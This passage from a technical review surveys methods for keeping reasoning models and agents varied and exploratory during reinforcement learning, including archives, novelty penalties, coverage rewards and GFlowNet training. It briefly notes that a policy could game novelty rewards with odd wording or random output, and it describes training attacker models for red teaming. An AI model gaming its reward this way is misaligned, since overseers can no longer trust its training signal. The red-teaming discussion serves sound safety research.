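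This seems to conflict with EliteReplay, which replays constantly and still gets most of GRPO's gain in accuracy, but the strength of replay may explain the difference. When Li and colleagues removed the solution-level weight from TAR, the replay loss counted as much as the GRPO objective, while in EliteReplay it counts about one nineteenth as much. The weight that switches replay on and off also makes it weaker on average, and Li and colleagues did not test whether a small constant weight would have worked as well. They also did not compare their varied store with a random one in training, so the best evidence that the choice of stored solutions matters still comes from SQL.

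### An archive of training problems

*DéjàQ* fills its archive with problems instead of solutions, and the archive changes as the model learns. It starts from templates for grade-school word problems. The descriptor is the story's setting, classified into eight hand-made categories such as professional, recreational and scientific.

A problem's fitness is its learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving it. This is highest when the model succeeds half the time. It is zero when the model always succeeds or always fails, which are also the cases in which GRPO learns nothing. With $K$ attempts and an observed success rate $\hat p$, the unbiased estimate is

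$$\hat l = \frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat p\,(1-\hat p)$$

so a problem that the model solves in two of eight attempts scores about 0.21. Because the model improves, stored scores decay over time, and *DéjàQ* measures them again whenever the problem comes up in training.

The model being trained also rewrites the problems. One template problem is to find how long a bank of fog takes to cover a city at constant speed. A setting rewrite moves the fog to a scientific experiment and keeps the numbers. A distractor rewrite adds an irrelevant sentence. A symbolic rewrite changes the mathematics, for example by making the fog slow down, so the model must also work out a new answer. As in Rainbow Teaming, a filter removes rewrites that are too similar to the original.

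The experiments used a model with seven billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent. GSM-Symbolic contains problems like the templates, and its P1 and P2 versions add one and two clauses, respectively, to each problem. GPT-5 wrote the last set, which mixes unusual settings and styles.

| | Base model | GRPO on the templates | Archive without rewriting | Setting rewrites only | All rewrites |
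|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | 88.0 | 85.4 | 87.6 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| P1 | 77.4 | 63.4 | 64.2 | 84.1 | 83.7 |
| P2 | 62.6 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| MATH-500 | 68.0 | 62.6 | 63.2 | 67.4 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5's problems | 86.6 | 81.6 | 79.6 | 86.6 | 89.0 |

*DéjàQ*'s large gains over GRPO are partly due to a weak baseline, since training on the templates alone made the model worse on every test in the table. Compared with the base model, *DéjàQ* clearly improved results on GSM-Symbolic and P1, but its gains on MATH-500 and GPT-5's problems were within the margin of error.

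The archive without rewriting used the same grid and fitness score but could only draw new problems from the templates. It did no better than ordinary GRPO overall, so the rewritten problems explain the improvement. The experiment did not test rewriting without the grid, so the contribution of MAP-Elites is unknown. It also measured only accuracy, and a model trained on varied problems could still have only one way of solving each.

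The fitness score has a weakness similar to that of the toxicity classifiers in red teaming. A rewritten problem can be unsolvable or have the wrong stored answer, and if the model sometimes gives the same wrong answer as the answer key, the problem looks learnable. When the untrained model rewrote problems in all three ways, GPT-5-mini judged 44% of the results invalid. With the trained model, the overall share was 37%, but the share for rewrites of the setting rose from 22% to 36%. High learnability was a sign of a valid problem with the untrained model, but with the trained model the most learnable problems were more likely to be invalid, so a search for learnability increasingly selected invalid problems.

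### Search that also updates the weights

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs, keeps a database of earlier programs and uses language models to improve them, without changing the models themselves. OpenEvolve, an open-source version, does the same with a MAP-Elites archive. *GAE* (2026) describes OpenEvolve as dividing the archive into islands that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. Good results from such systems are evidence about search, but they don't show how an archive affects training.

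*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) builds on OpenEvolve and adds training of the model. It is applied to open mathematical problems with a numerical score, such as packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. At each step, the system draws 32 programs from the database and the model writes 16 revisions of each. The system then updates the model with GRPO, using the scores of all 512 revisions, and adds the revisions to the database. Successful revisions therefore affect both the model's weights and the programs it later starts from.

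Most revisions of a strong program make it worse, so a model trained on the score alone could learn to return the program unchanged. ThetaEvolve penalizes any revision that is identical, apart from comments, to a program already in the database. This novelty penalty covers the whole database, but a trivial edit to the code would presumably escape it.

An eight-billion-parameter model reached a total radius of 2.63598308 for the circles, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.63586276. It also beat AlphaEvolve without any weight updates, so this record is not evidence that training helps. Better evidence comes from a comparison across two models and four problems, with three seeds each, in which search with reinforcement learning consistently outperformed search alone. The trained models also made faster progress when they later searched with fixed weights, even on other problems. Reinforcement learning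 in a static environment, without the changing database, did not give the same improvement.

The database and the training therefore improve each other, but it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from variety. A database that held only good programs would also supply better starting points. Wang and colleagues found that a larger database gave better final results as the search grew longer, which is consistent with a benefit from variety, but they mainly studied the database's size and did not isolate the effect of the grid.

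Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, do without a grid. They train a 120-billion-parameter model on a single problem, keep the best solution and have no further use for the policy. To choose which stored solution $s$ to build on, they score each one by

$$Q(s) + c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}$$

Here $Q(s)$ is the best reward reached from $s$ so far, $P(s)$ is higher for solutions that rank higher in the store, $T$ is the total number of expansions, and $n(s)$ is the number of expansions of $s$ and its descendants. The constant $c$ sets the strength of exploration. For two solutions of equal rank, the second term is ten times as large when $n(s) = 0$ as when $n(s) = 9$. This term works like a count-based novelty bonus, except that it affects only the choice of starting point. The policy receives no reward for writing something unusual, so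 training gives it no incentive to produce odd wording.

The training objective, in contrast, favours the best result over the average. It weights each rollout with reward $R$ by $e^{\beta R}$, divided by the average of $e^{\beta R}$ over the policy's rollouts. If one of 64 rollouts has a reward of 1.0 and the others have 0.9, then with $\beta$ = 50 the best one gets a weight of about 45 and each of the others about 0.3. This works here because only one solution has to be good, but it would be a poor choice for preserving several good strategies.

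Yuksekgonul and colleagues report new best results on most of the problems they tried. For one GPU program, they cut the running time from 4,531 microseconds, the best human result, to 2,198. They compared their method with OpenEvolve and with drawing the same number of samples, 25,600, independently from the same model. The OpenEvolve comparison is less reliable because OpenEvolve's long prompts often left the model too little room for its response.

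Both systems depend on graded scores. Unlike a right-or-wrong check, a graded score can identify a slightly better circle packing as a useful starting point, even if it is far from the record.

### Descriptors for reasoning without formal structure

The descriptor problem is easier for SQL because a program can parse a query. But an unnecessary step can change the parse tree without changing the strategy. In one example from Moussa and colleagues, a query finds the football team with the most goals by selecting the match with the maximum score. Another query does the same, then sorts the results, which all have the same score, and keeps the first one. The evaluation counts these as separate strategies.

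It is also uncertain whether the solutions are correct. Another printed query is meant to find the rarest element in a set of molecules, but it also joins a table of connections between atoms, so it can count an atom several times. It returns the right answer on the test database but would fail on others. An archive that selects for unusual solutions may well collect more solutions with this kind of flaw than ordinary sampling does.

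*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) keeps an archive of programs that define what a learning agent observes and what earns it reward. The archive's descriptors are the number of values the agent observes and the size of the reward program's parse tree. Simple structural measures like these are objective and easy to compute for most programs, but two programs of the same size can implement quite different ideas.

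A mathematical solution in ordinary prose has no parse tree that would distinguish pairing from squaring. Embeddings, as in TAR, need no categories, but the solution farthest from the rest may differ only in its unusual formatting. People can define the categories, as *DéjàQ* did with its settings, but a model's output can vary in ways they did not foresee. During development, smaller models started to rewrite the problems in Spanish, which the grid did not record as a difference. The settings also describe only the story around a problem, not how to solve it.

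The most direct option is to have a labeler like the one in EliteReplay read correct solutions to mathematics problems and draw up a list of methods. Checking the result would be harder. For SQL, Moussa and colleagues measured variety with a program that didn't use the labeler's judgments, although it looks at many of the same structural features as the search. In mathematics, the check would probably need a second language model, with people reviewing a sample of its decisions, as Yu and colleagues did.

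A flawed descriptor does less harm in a fixed archive than in a novelty bonus, which a policy can learn to exploit. EliteReplay uses its search descriptor before training starts and does not reward the policy for reaching new cells. A poor descriptor therefore wastes cells on superficial variants, but it gives the policy no incentive to produce more of them than the archive contains.

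## Training experiments with agents that act over many turns

Novelty is easier to define for an agent, a model that acts in an environment and sees the result before it acts again. In a text game, each action returns a short description of what the agent now sees, and a program can check whether that description has appeared before. If the agent gives a new reason for opening the same drawer, the description doesn't change, so the new reason doesn't count as novelty.

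Exploring is harder, though, because runs are longer and most environments give a reward only at the end. Suppose a task has five stages in a fixed order and the agent gets through each stage it reaches 30% of the time. It finishes the task in about 0.24% of runs, so in almost every group of eight, all the runs fail and GRPO gets no learning signal.

### Going round in circles

ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks, in which an agent moves between pieces of furniture, picks up objects and uses appliances. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) show a typical failure by a small model trained with PPO, whose task is to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. The agent finds the mug in three steps and carries it to the sink, but then repeats a command to go to where it already is. It receives the message "Nothing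 happens." on 31 of the 50 steps and never cools the mug.

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) found the same habit in agents they had trained only to complete tasks. In failed runs, 63.4% of actions were repeats, and the agents recovered from none of their errors.

This repetition happens within a run, whereas the narrowing in red teaming and mathematics happens across runs. An agent can have one problem without the other. If eight runs all fetch and cool the mug by the same steps, no run contains a loop, but the agent has shown only one way to do the task. A reward for reaching new states within a run can break a loop without rewarding the agent for finding a second strategy.

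### Counting attempts and turns

Pass@k does not account for how many times an agent may use its tools in each attempt, which also affects its chance of success. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore define PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds when each run may use up to $T$ rounds of interaction. It equals ordinary pass@k when $T = 0$, and its estimator has the same form but counts runs that succeed within the limit instead of correct answers.

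The second number matters most for what the researchers call bridge questions, such as the nationality of a film's director. The agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. Zhai and colleagues argue that no number of attempts with a single search can make up for the missing second one, but most of the bridge questions they tested evidently did not need a second search. With 64 attempts, the untrained model answered 3 of 100 without searching, 67 with one search, 76 with two and 77 with five.

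The experiment used a seven-billion-parameter model and three sets of 100 test problems. The first set contained mathematics problems, which the agent attempted without a search tool. The second contained comparison questions, which need two facts that the agent can look up in either order, and the third contained bridge questions. For each comparison or bridge question, the agent could search ten stored paragraphs, two of which were relevant.

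Zhai and colleagues trained two versions of the model on the same 200 comparison and bridge questions. One learned by GRPO, with a reward of 1 for an exactly correct answer, and the other by imitating one worked example per question. The table shows how many problems each version solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches where the tool was available.

| | Mathematics | Comparison questions | Bridge questions |
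|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 84 | 82 | 77 |
| Imitation | 89 | 85 | 73 |
| Reinforcement learning | 84 | 86 | 81 |
| Newly solved after reinforcement learning | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| No longer solved after reinforcement learning | 3 | 1 | 1 |

On bridge questions, reinforcement learning lowered the agent's success rate with one attempt from 36.3% to 33.5%, but with 64 attempts the agent solved four more questions after training than before. Yue and colleagues found the reverse for static reasoning, where the base model caught up as the number of samples grew. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning gave the agent new abilities on tasks whose steps build on one another.

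The counts are too small to support that conclusion. In every column, including mathematics, which the training did not cover, six problems were solved by only one of the two models. If the base model and the trained model were equally good at bridge questions, a split at least as uneven as five to one would still occur about 22% of the time. The trained model's score also rose by three questions, from 78 to 81, over the last 150 of its 1,000 training steps, almost as much as its lead over the base model.

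The results also don't show that the effect is specific to bridge questions. Zhai and colleagues call the expansion substantial on bridge questions and small on comparison questions, yet the gains and losses are identical. The comparison result also partly reflects the choice of $T$, since the base model solved 84 of those questions when it was limited to one search. According to a proof in the paper, PASS@(k,T) can't fall as $T$ grows, but the base model's success with one attempt at comparison questions fell from 31.6% with two searches to 18.6% with five. The proof assumes that an agent leaves the extra rounds unused, but a real agent may keep searching when it should answer.

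Even a larger lead for the trained model at 64 attempts would not prove that the base model lacked the ability, since the base model might succeed too rarely to show it in 64 attempts. Consistent with this possibility, Zhai and colleagues find that training mostly shifted probability among strategies the base model already had. On the five newly solved bridge questions, the base model had retrieved a useful first paragraph but failed to use it properly in the next search.

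The comparison with imitation is stronger. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved nine bridge questions that the imitating version missed, and missed one that the imitating version solved. Chance would produce a split this uneven about 2% of the time. Zhai and colleagues credit the agent's own exploration. However, the imitating version may have done worse because its worked examples followed a fixed template and were stilted.

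Plain reinforcement learning did not make the agent's searches less varied. Over 64 runs per bridge question, the base model produced about 40 different sequences of queries, the model trained with reinforcement learning about 45, and the imitating model about 15. These counts overstate the variety of strategies because they include sequences that differ only in wording. Even so, there is little sign here that reinforcement learning causes a collapse in variety that a novelty bonus could prevent.

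### A bonus run that stopped early

Zhai and colleagues also tried such a bonus, adding 0.1 to a run's reward if no other run in the batch retrieved the same set of paragraphs. The agent trained this way solved 78 bridge questions, one more than the base model. It solved four that the base model had missed and missed three that the base model had solved. Plain reinforcement learning produced a net gain of four questions.

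This is very weak evidence against bonuses, because a memory conflict on a shared computing cluster ended the run at step 700 of 1,000. Plain reinforcement learning had also solved 78 questions at step 850, the nearest checkpoint with a published score. Zhai and colleagues call the result indicative and plan to repeat the run.

The bonus may also have been a poor fit for the task. States are easy to compare here, but a new set of paragraphs is often worse. Only two of the ten paragraphs are relevant to a question, so runs that retrieve exactly those two share the same set and earn no bonus. A run that adds an irrelevant paragraph or misses the answer altogether can earn it.

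### A penalty for seeing the same thing twice

Dupty and colleagues use a penalty in place of a bonus. The program stores every observation from the current run, and whenever a new observation exactly matches a stored one, the agent loses $\gamma$. Over a run with $L$ observations, of which $|s_L|$ are distinct, the total is

$$R_{\text{intrinsic}} = -\gamma\,(L - |s_L|)$$

They set $\gamma$ to one fortieth of the reward for success. In the run with the mug, the agent would get no penalty for the first "Nothing happens." and penalties totaling at least three quarters of the reward for success for the other 30. The first failure isn't penalized because it may teach the agent something. Since every invalid action in ALFWorld returns the same message, the agent can't avoid the penalty by switching to a different invalid action.

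This design removes a weakness of novelty bonuses for reasoning. A model can get a bonus for surprising text by choosing odd words, but in ALFWorld the observations come from the game, so the agent has to change its situation to get a new observation. A new observation also adds nothing to the reward, so the agent can't raise its reward by wandering.

In the controlled test, Dupty and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO for 100 steps, one with the penalty and one without. Both then played the same 128 episodes in familiar rooms and 128 in new ones. The table gives percentages.

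| | Familiar rooms, no penalty | Familiar rooms, penalty | New rooms, no penalty | New rooms, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 39.1 | 57.8 | 34.4 | 52.3 |
| Steps with a repeated observation | 59.3 | 37.0 | 61.8 | 36.6 |
| Episodes in which the agent found the object | 76.6 | 87.5 | 64.8 | 85.9 |

Success rose by about 18 points in both settings, a much larger effect than the novelty bonuses had in mathematics. During training, repetition fell before most of the gain in success, which supports the explanation that less looping led to more discoveries. However, the comparison rests on one run of each kind, and both agents were still improving when training ended. The penalty may have sped up learning without raising the success rate the agent would eventually reach.

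After 300 steps, the agent with the penalty completed 94.0% of tasks in ALFWorld and 78.3% of tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. GiGPO, a relative of GRPO designed for agents, completed 86.7% and 65.0%, and ProxMO, a later method, completed 90.6% and 67.1%. Dupty and colleagues took these baseline results from earlier papers. They also retrained GiGPO themselves, and it completed 82.8% of tasks in new ALFWorld rooms, compared with 94.5% for their agent. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the training algorithms also differ and there is no 300-step run of PPO without the penalty.

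Some of the evidence on repetition is hard to interpret. In WebShop, 40.8% of the new agent's steps were still repetitive, compared with 43.3% for GiGPO, so less repetition can hardly explain a 13-point gain. For ALFWorld, one table gives average episode lengths of 32 steps for GiGPO and 22 for the new agent, while another gives about 15 and 13, with no explanation of why the tables differ.

The results depended heavily on the size of the penalty. When it was a tenth of the success reward, training became unstable, and when it was a hundredth, the agent did no better than the baseline. With the larger penalty, the 30 repeated messages in the mug example would have led to a total penalty three times the success reward.

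### Rewarding an agent for looking around

Ye and colleagues train exploration as a separate skill. They measure it by exploration checkpoint coverage, the share of listed facts about an environment that an agent discovers in a run. A program compiles the list from the simulator's internal state. The list includes places the agent can reach, objects it can use and actions that work on them, such as opening a particular drawer.

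They first used this measure to test how well models explore without a task. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, covered an average of 22.2% and 28.5% of the checkpoints across three text simulations (ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextCraft). After GRPO with a reward for completing tasks, their coverage fell to 12.6% and 18.8%. Coverage may have dropped partly because the trained models didn't follow the instruction to explore. In one example, the trained agent read the description of a bedroom and declared itself finished on its first step.

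Poor exploration can make an agent worse at its task. In the "explore-then-act" procedure, an agent explores before it is given a task and writes notes on what it learns, which are added to its prompt when the task arrives. Qwen3-4B completed 23.4% of tasks when it started at once and 21.2% when it explored first. In ALFWorld, notes from only ten steps of exploration lowered success even when they came from an agent trained to explore. Ye and colleagues blame incomplete and noisy notes, which take up space in the prompt and can mislead the agent.

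Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model released in November 2025, covered 89.5% of the checkpoints without any of this training, so the exploration deficit in the small models may be much smaller in the strongest ones. Its notes raised Qwen3-4B's success rate by 8.6 points.

To train exploration, Ye and colleagues mix two kinds of rollout. In five of every six rollouts, the agent earns a reward for completing a task. In the remaining one, it has no task and its reward is its coverage. GRPO compares the exploration rollouts with one another, so coverage is never added to the task reward. This removes the need to tune a weight between the two rewards, but the mixing ratio still needs tuning. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the three simulations.

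| | Qwen2.5-7B, starting at once | Qwen2.5-7B, exploring first | Qwen3-4B, starting at once | Qwen3-4B, exploring first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.9 | 24.2 | 23.4 | 21.2 |
| Task reward only | 68.4 | 67.4 | 73.9 | 73.5 |
| Coverage reward only | 39.0 | 43.1 | 48.7 | 52.1 |
| Both kinds of rollout | 70.9 | 73.1 | 77.2 | 79.5 |

Mixed training raised scores by 2.5 points for one model and 3.3 for the other, even when the agent started its task without exploring first. Letting the agent explore first added a little over two more points. Training on coverage alone was a poor substitute for training on the task reward, although it made both models better at tasks they had not trained on.

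The training mixture had to consist mostly of task rollouts. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B completed 90.5% of tasks when trained with five task rollouts for every exploration rollout, 84.6% with task rollouts only, and 60.9% with ten exploration rollouts for every task rollout. With five exploration rollouts for every task rollout, exploring before attempting the task lowered success from 79.5% to 73.2%, so even heavy exploration training did not guarantee useful notes.

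Ye and colleagues did not test whether variety explains the gains. Coverage is a graded reward, so GRPO can learn from it even when every attempt at a task would fail, and another graded reward might have helped as much. In ALFWorld, the checkpoints also include all the objects that the tasks involve, so the agent learns from the reward where to find things it will need. The reward also does not favour differences between runs, so eight runs that inspect the same furniture in the same order all get the full reward if they cover everything.

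Exploring first also takes extra steps, up to 100 in the test without tasks. Ye and colleagues do not compare it with the obvious alternative of using the same number of steps for a second attempt at the task.

### Code that has not run before

Observations in a web application are messier than those in a text game. A page can change its wording or layout when nothing important has happened. In Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, the novelty signal comes from the application's code instead. If $C(t)$ is the number of lines, branches, statements and functions that have run by step $t$, the reward is

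$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C(t) > C(t-1) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Pressing a button for the first time usually earns a reward of 1, and pressing it again earns 0 unless it now does something new. The count carries over when the browser returns to the start page, so the agent can't collect the same reward in every episode. Like the red-teaming curiosity reward, this reward depends on past behaviour across many runs, but here repeated behaviour earns nothing from the second time on.

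This method, called JAMEL, trains the model by imitation, without reinforcement learning. A general-purpose language model first explored 86 web applications. Tian and colleagues kept the steps of each episode up to the last one that ran new code, and discarded episodes with no such step. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model to imitate the roughly 24,000 remaining steps. A second, frozen model compresses each earlier step into a single vector. The trained model receives these vectors, which serve as a record of what it has already tried, along with the current page.

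On ten unfamiliar applications, JAMEL's agent ran new code on an average of 20.7 of its 50 steps. Two open agents with eight billion parameters averaged 8.4 and 5.9 such steps. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with its full history in the prompt, averaged 19.9 with text alone and 20.9 with screenshots. JAMEL used about 2,100 input tokens per step, while Gemini used about 38,000 with text alone.

The saving in tokens is clear, but the benefit for exploration is less clear. The two open agents were built to carry out users' tasks, whereas Tian and colleagues selected their training data for the same behaviour that the test rewards. They report no version with the same training data but no memory, so the contribution of the memory is unknown. They also measured only code coverage, so an agent that opens every menu in a travel application scores well whether or not it could book a train. In future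 work, they plan to have the agent use what it has learned to carry out tasks.

### Archives of states

Go-Explore keeps an archive of states an agent has reached in its environment, much as MAP-Elites keeps an archive of solutions. Ecoffet and colleagues introduced it for hard video games and summed up the idea in the title of a later paper, *First return, then explore*. The archive groups similar states into cells and stores a good route to each cell. The search picks a stored state, returns to it, explores from there and adds any new cells it reaches. If it finds a better route to a known cell, it replaces the old one.

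MAP-Elites makes a new solution by changing a stored one, whereas Go-Explore continues from a stored state, so earlier progress is not lost. In the task with five stages, an agent that starts from the beginning each time needs about 400 runs on average to succeed once. If the search could save its progress after every stage and always continue from the furthest point, it would need about 17 short attempts. In a real search, the most promising state is unknown, so the archive keeps many states.

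Deciding which states are similar is also difficult when states are text. Tian and colleagues describe several successors, including Intelligent Go-Explore, which uses a language model to judge similarity. XTX combines curiosity with imitation of earlier runs, and GLoW stores valuable discoveries and learns from trial and error close to the current state.

An archive of this kind contains routes that the policy still has to learn. The search also needs to be able to return to a stored state. A simulator can usually restore a state exactly, but a live website often can't, and repeating the same actions there may lead somewhere else. Tian and colleagues note that some tree-search methods for text games don't need to restore states.

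### A map of things to try

*APEX* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive that needs no restoring and does not train weights. Its agent plays the same game many times, and only its prompts and stored notes change between episodes. The usual narrowing still occurs in this setting. Reflexion, an earlier method in which the agent writes advice to itself after each episode, learned a reliable route to a reward of 40 in a small maze but never found the reward of 80, which an agent with no memory sometimes found. Reusing advice based on what worked last time can therefore cause narrowing even when the model's weights don't change.

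APEX stores a map of milestones, such as collecting a lantern, with links that show which ones have to come first. For each milestone $v$, it records the number of visits $n(v)$, the average reward $\bar r(v)$ and the variance of the reward. To choose the next milestone, it draws a random score for each one that is currently available from a normal distribution with

$$\text{mean } \bar r(v), \qquad \text{standard deviation } \sqrt{\text{Var}(v)/n(v)}$$

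and picks the highest. This is Thompson sampling, a classical way to balance new and familiar options. Suppose one milestone has an average reward of 10 after 16 visits, another has an average of 8 after two, and both have a variance of 16. The second wins about 25% of the time. Once it too has 16 visits, with the same average, it wins about 8% of the time. Milestones that the agent has never tried always come first.

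Every few episodes, a language model reads summaries of recent play and adds milestones for options that the agent saw but did not take. In one game, it added a milestone for opening a chest that the agent had passed many times, and the average score rose from 28 to 43.

APEX beat all five alternatives on nine text games from the Jericho collection, with Gemini 3 Flash as the model throughout. The table gives average scores over the last five of 50 episodes in the three games that Li and colleagues used for their ablations.

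| | Zork1 | Pentari | Ztuu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best alternative method | 59.8 | 19.0 | 25.0 |
| APEX | 73.0 | 46.0 | 29.0 |
| Without milestones for untried options | 65.0 | 24.0 | 5.0 |
| Milestones in a plain list, without links | 52.1 | 27.0 | 12.0 |
| Occasional random choices in place of Thompson sampling | 48.0 | 35.0 | 1.0 |

Every part of the design seems to matter. Removing the milestones for untried options cut the score by about half in Pentari and by more than four fifths in Ztuu. This is the clearest evidence in these agent studies that deliberately looking for alternatives improves results. As in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' method, novelty affects only what the system tries next, not the reward.

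On WebArena, a set of working websites built for testing agents, the agent made five attempts at each of 812 tasks. Averaged over the last three attempts, APEX scored highest on all five types of site, by 1.3 to 14.4 points. Its largest lead was on forum tasks, over an agent that simply kept past transcripts in its prompt. Much of that lead depended on practice at the same task. On forum tasks the agent had not tried before, the lead was 3.9 points. On untried tasks for one other type of site, the simpler agent was slightly ahead.

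These results don't show whether training would preserve the strategies. The map leaves the model itself unchanged, so removing it returns the model to its earlier behavior. The method also depends on tasks that divide into milestones, and it can propose only options that have some evidence in past episodes.

### From closed worlds to open ones

Most of this evidence comes from closed simulations. ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, TextCraft and the Jericho games are text worlds with fixed rules. WebShop contains about a million real product listings, but the shop is simulated, and Zhai and colleagues' search tool searches only its ten paragraphs. WebArena and the applications used for JAMEL are closer to ordinary software, but they are also test environments where an agent's mistakes have no lasting consequences.

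The novelty signals depend on this setting. In Dupty and colleagues' experiments, the prompt lists the currently possible actions, and ALFWorld describes the same situation in the same words every time. On a live website, a clock or a changing advertisement would make every page look new, and the penalty would never apply. An agent that can write and run code could make every step look new by printing a different random number each time. Dupty and colleagues suggest comparing meanings instead of exact text in noisier environments. That would reintroduce the learned measures of similarity that caused problems in mathematics.

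Coverage is similarly limited because, although a program can list every drawer in a simulated bedroom, nobody can list everything worth discovering on the open web or in a company's files. Code coverage doesn't require such a list, but it requires access to the code, and the version in JAMEL counts only code that runs in the browser.

The studies with the clearest gains also measured success on single attempts or average scores over repeated play. Only Zhai and colleagues drew many samples per problem and compared them with the base model, and no study counted how many different correct ways of doing a task the agent retained. The penalty for repeated observations may well make an agent much better at ALFWorld while leaving it with only one way to do a task such as cooling a mug.

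Trying unfamiliar actions also does little lasting harm in a simulation, because the next episode starts afresh. With a real email account or a shared folder, the first attempt at an unknown action might send a message or delete a file. Ye and colleagues recommend permission controls, monitoring and human oversight for this reason. Such limits would also restrict which new states an agent could reach.

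## One algorithm on both tasks, and where the methods came from

If attackers and reasoning models lose diversity for the same reason, one algorithm should help both. Researchers have tried distribution matching on both, which trains a policy to sample outputs in proportion to their reward.

### Trajectory balance

The usual tool is a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021 for building objects such as graphs piece by piece. Generating text this way is like running water from a single source through branching pipes. Each branch is a choice of next token, each outlet is a finished text, and the policy determines how the water divides. Training aims to make the flow at each outlet equal that text's reward $R(y)$. If it succeeds, the flow at the source, $Z$, is the sum of all the rewards, and each text has probability $R(y)/Z$.

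The trajectory-balance loss checks this condition for one text at a time:

$$L(y) = \big(\log Z + \log \pi(y) - \log R(y)\big)^2$$

Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible texts, so $Z$, called the normalizer or partition function, needs an estimate.

For language models, researchers usually set $R(y) = \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_0$ is the base model and $r$ is the ordinary reward. Sampling in proportion to this $R$ gives the optimum of KL-regularized training. In the earlier example with two correct strategies, A and B, and $\beta = 0.1$, the target probabilities are 0.80 for A, 0.20 for B, and almost zero for wrong answers.

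Suppose training has instead moved the policy to 0.85 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.10 for wrong answers. With the right $Z$, the bracketed quantity is the logarithm of the ratio of each current probability to its target. It is +0.06 for A, −1.39 for B and +6.6 for wrong answers. The update makes wrong answers much less likely, B more likely and A slightly less likely. GRPO without a KL penalty would reinforce both A and B.

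But a KL penalty would make the same correction. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) prove in *FlowRL* that the loss has the same expected gradient as the KL divergence from the policy to the target, which is what KL-regularized training minimizes. On fresh rollouts, distribution matching is therefore equivalent to KL-regularized reinforcement learning. In practice, they differ because the distribution-matching loss remains valid for texts from an older policy or a stored collection.

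### From attacks to reasoning

This use of GFlowNets grew out of work on reasoning. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned language models with a GFlowNet loss to sample chains of thought, the intermediate steps before an answer. In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) apply the loss to an attacker and call Hu and colleagues' work the closest to their own.

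Their reward multiplies a toxicity score by the prompt's probability under the pretrained attacker, with a separate exponent on each factor. The exponents are hard to set. In one of their examples, three prompts all score close to the maximum for toxicity, but the logarithms of their probability factors are about −83, −88 and −26. Sampling in proportion to reward would produce the third prompt more than 10²⁴ times as often as either of the others. Distribution matching therefore keeps producing several good outputs only if the base model assigns them similar probabilities.

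Lee and colleagues therefore add a second stage. During GFlowNet training, they store every prompt that passes thresholds for toxicity and fluency. They then discard the trained attacker and fine-tune the original pretrained model on the stored prompts, weighted equally. This takes under 5% of the training time and produces an attacker that is both varied and effective. It also turns a varied history of prompts into a varied final policy, which novelty bonuses do not ensure. EliteReplay's ablation suggests a limit to this approach for reasoning, since a model that gained variety from fine-tuning on an archive lost it when plain GRPO followed.

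Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, used the loss for grade-school mathematics, summarization and red teaming. Four of the ten authors had worked on the attacker paper. In their system, several processors write responses to a shared store while another trains on samples from it, so none has to wait for the others. Training was at least four times as fast as with standard methods, and the results were as good or better. The shared store works because the loss can use old samples, so the advantage of distribution matching here is mainly speed.

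Zhu and colleagues' method, FlowRL, moved to harder mathematics and programming, with solutions of up to 8,000 tokens. The logarithm of a solution's probability is a sum over its tokens, so long solutions made the gradients explode. They divided this sum by the number of tokens and reweighted rollouts from slightly outdated policies. A small neural network estimates $\log Z$ from the prompt. With a 32-billion-parameter model, FlowRL averaged 48.4% over six mathematics tests, compared with 38.3% for GRPO and 43.3% for PPO. With a seven-billion-parameter model, it led GRPO by only about three points.

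FlowRL scales rewards within each group, as GRPO does, so its loss does not match one fixed reward distribution. A correct answer has a scaled reward of 1.73 when two of eight rollouts are right and 0.58 when six are right. FlowRL multiplies these values by 15 in the exponent, so the target for the same answer changes as the model improves.

### Three ways to avoid learning Z

$Z$ also caused trouble in red teaming. According to *Stable-GFlowNet*, errors in the learned estimate produce unstable gradients, and noisy rewards make matters worse. The target's replies vary from one attempt to the next, and toxicity classifiers can give gibberish a score of 0.2 or 0.3. The method removes $Z$ by comparing two prompts:

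$$L(y_1, y_2) = \left(\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} - \log\frac{R(y_1)}{R(y_2)}\right)^2$$

Since $Z$ is the same for both prompts, it cancels. The loss is zero for every pair only when the policy samples in proportion to reward, so the optimum does not change.

Bartoldson and colleagues had already avoided a learned $Z$ by estimating $\log Z$ as the mean of $\log R(y) - \log \pi(y)$ over the group of responses to the same prompt. Averaging the pairwise loss over all pairs in a batch gives exactly twice the group loss, so the two methods' updates differ only in size.

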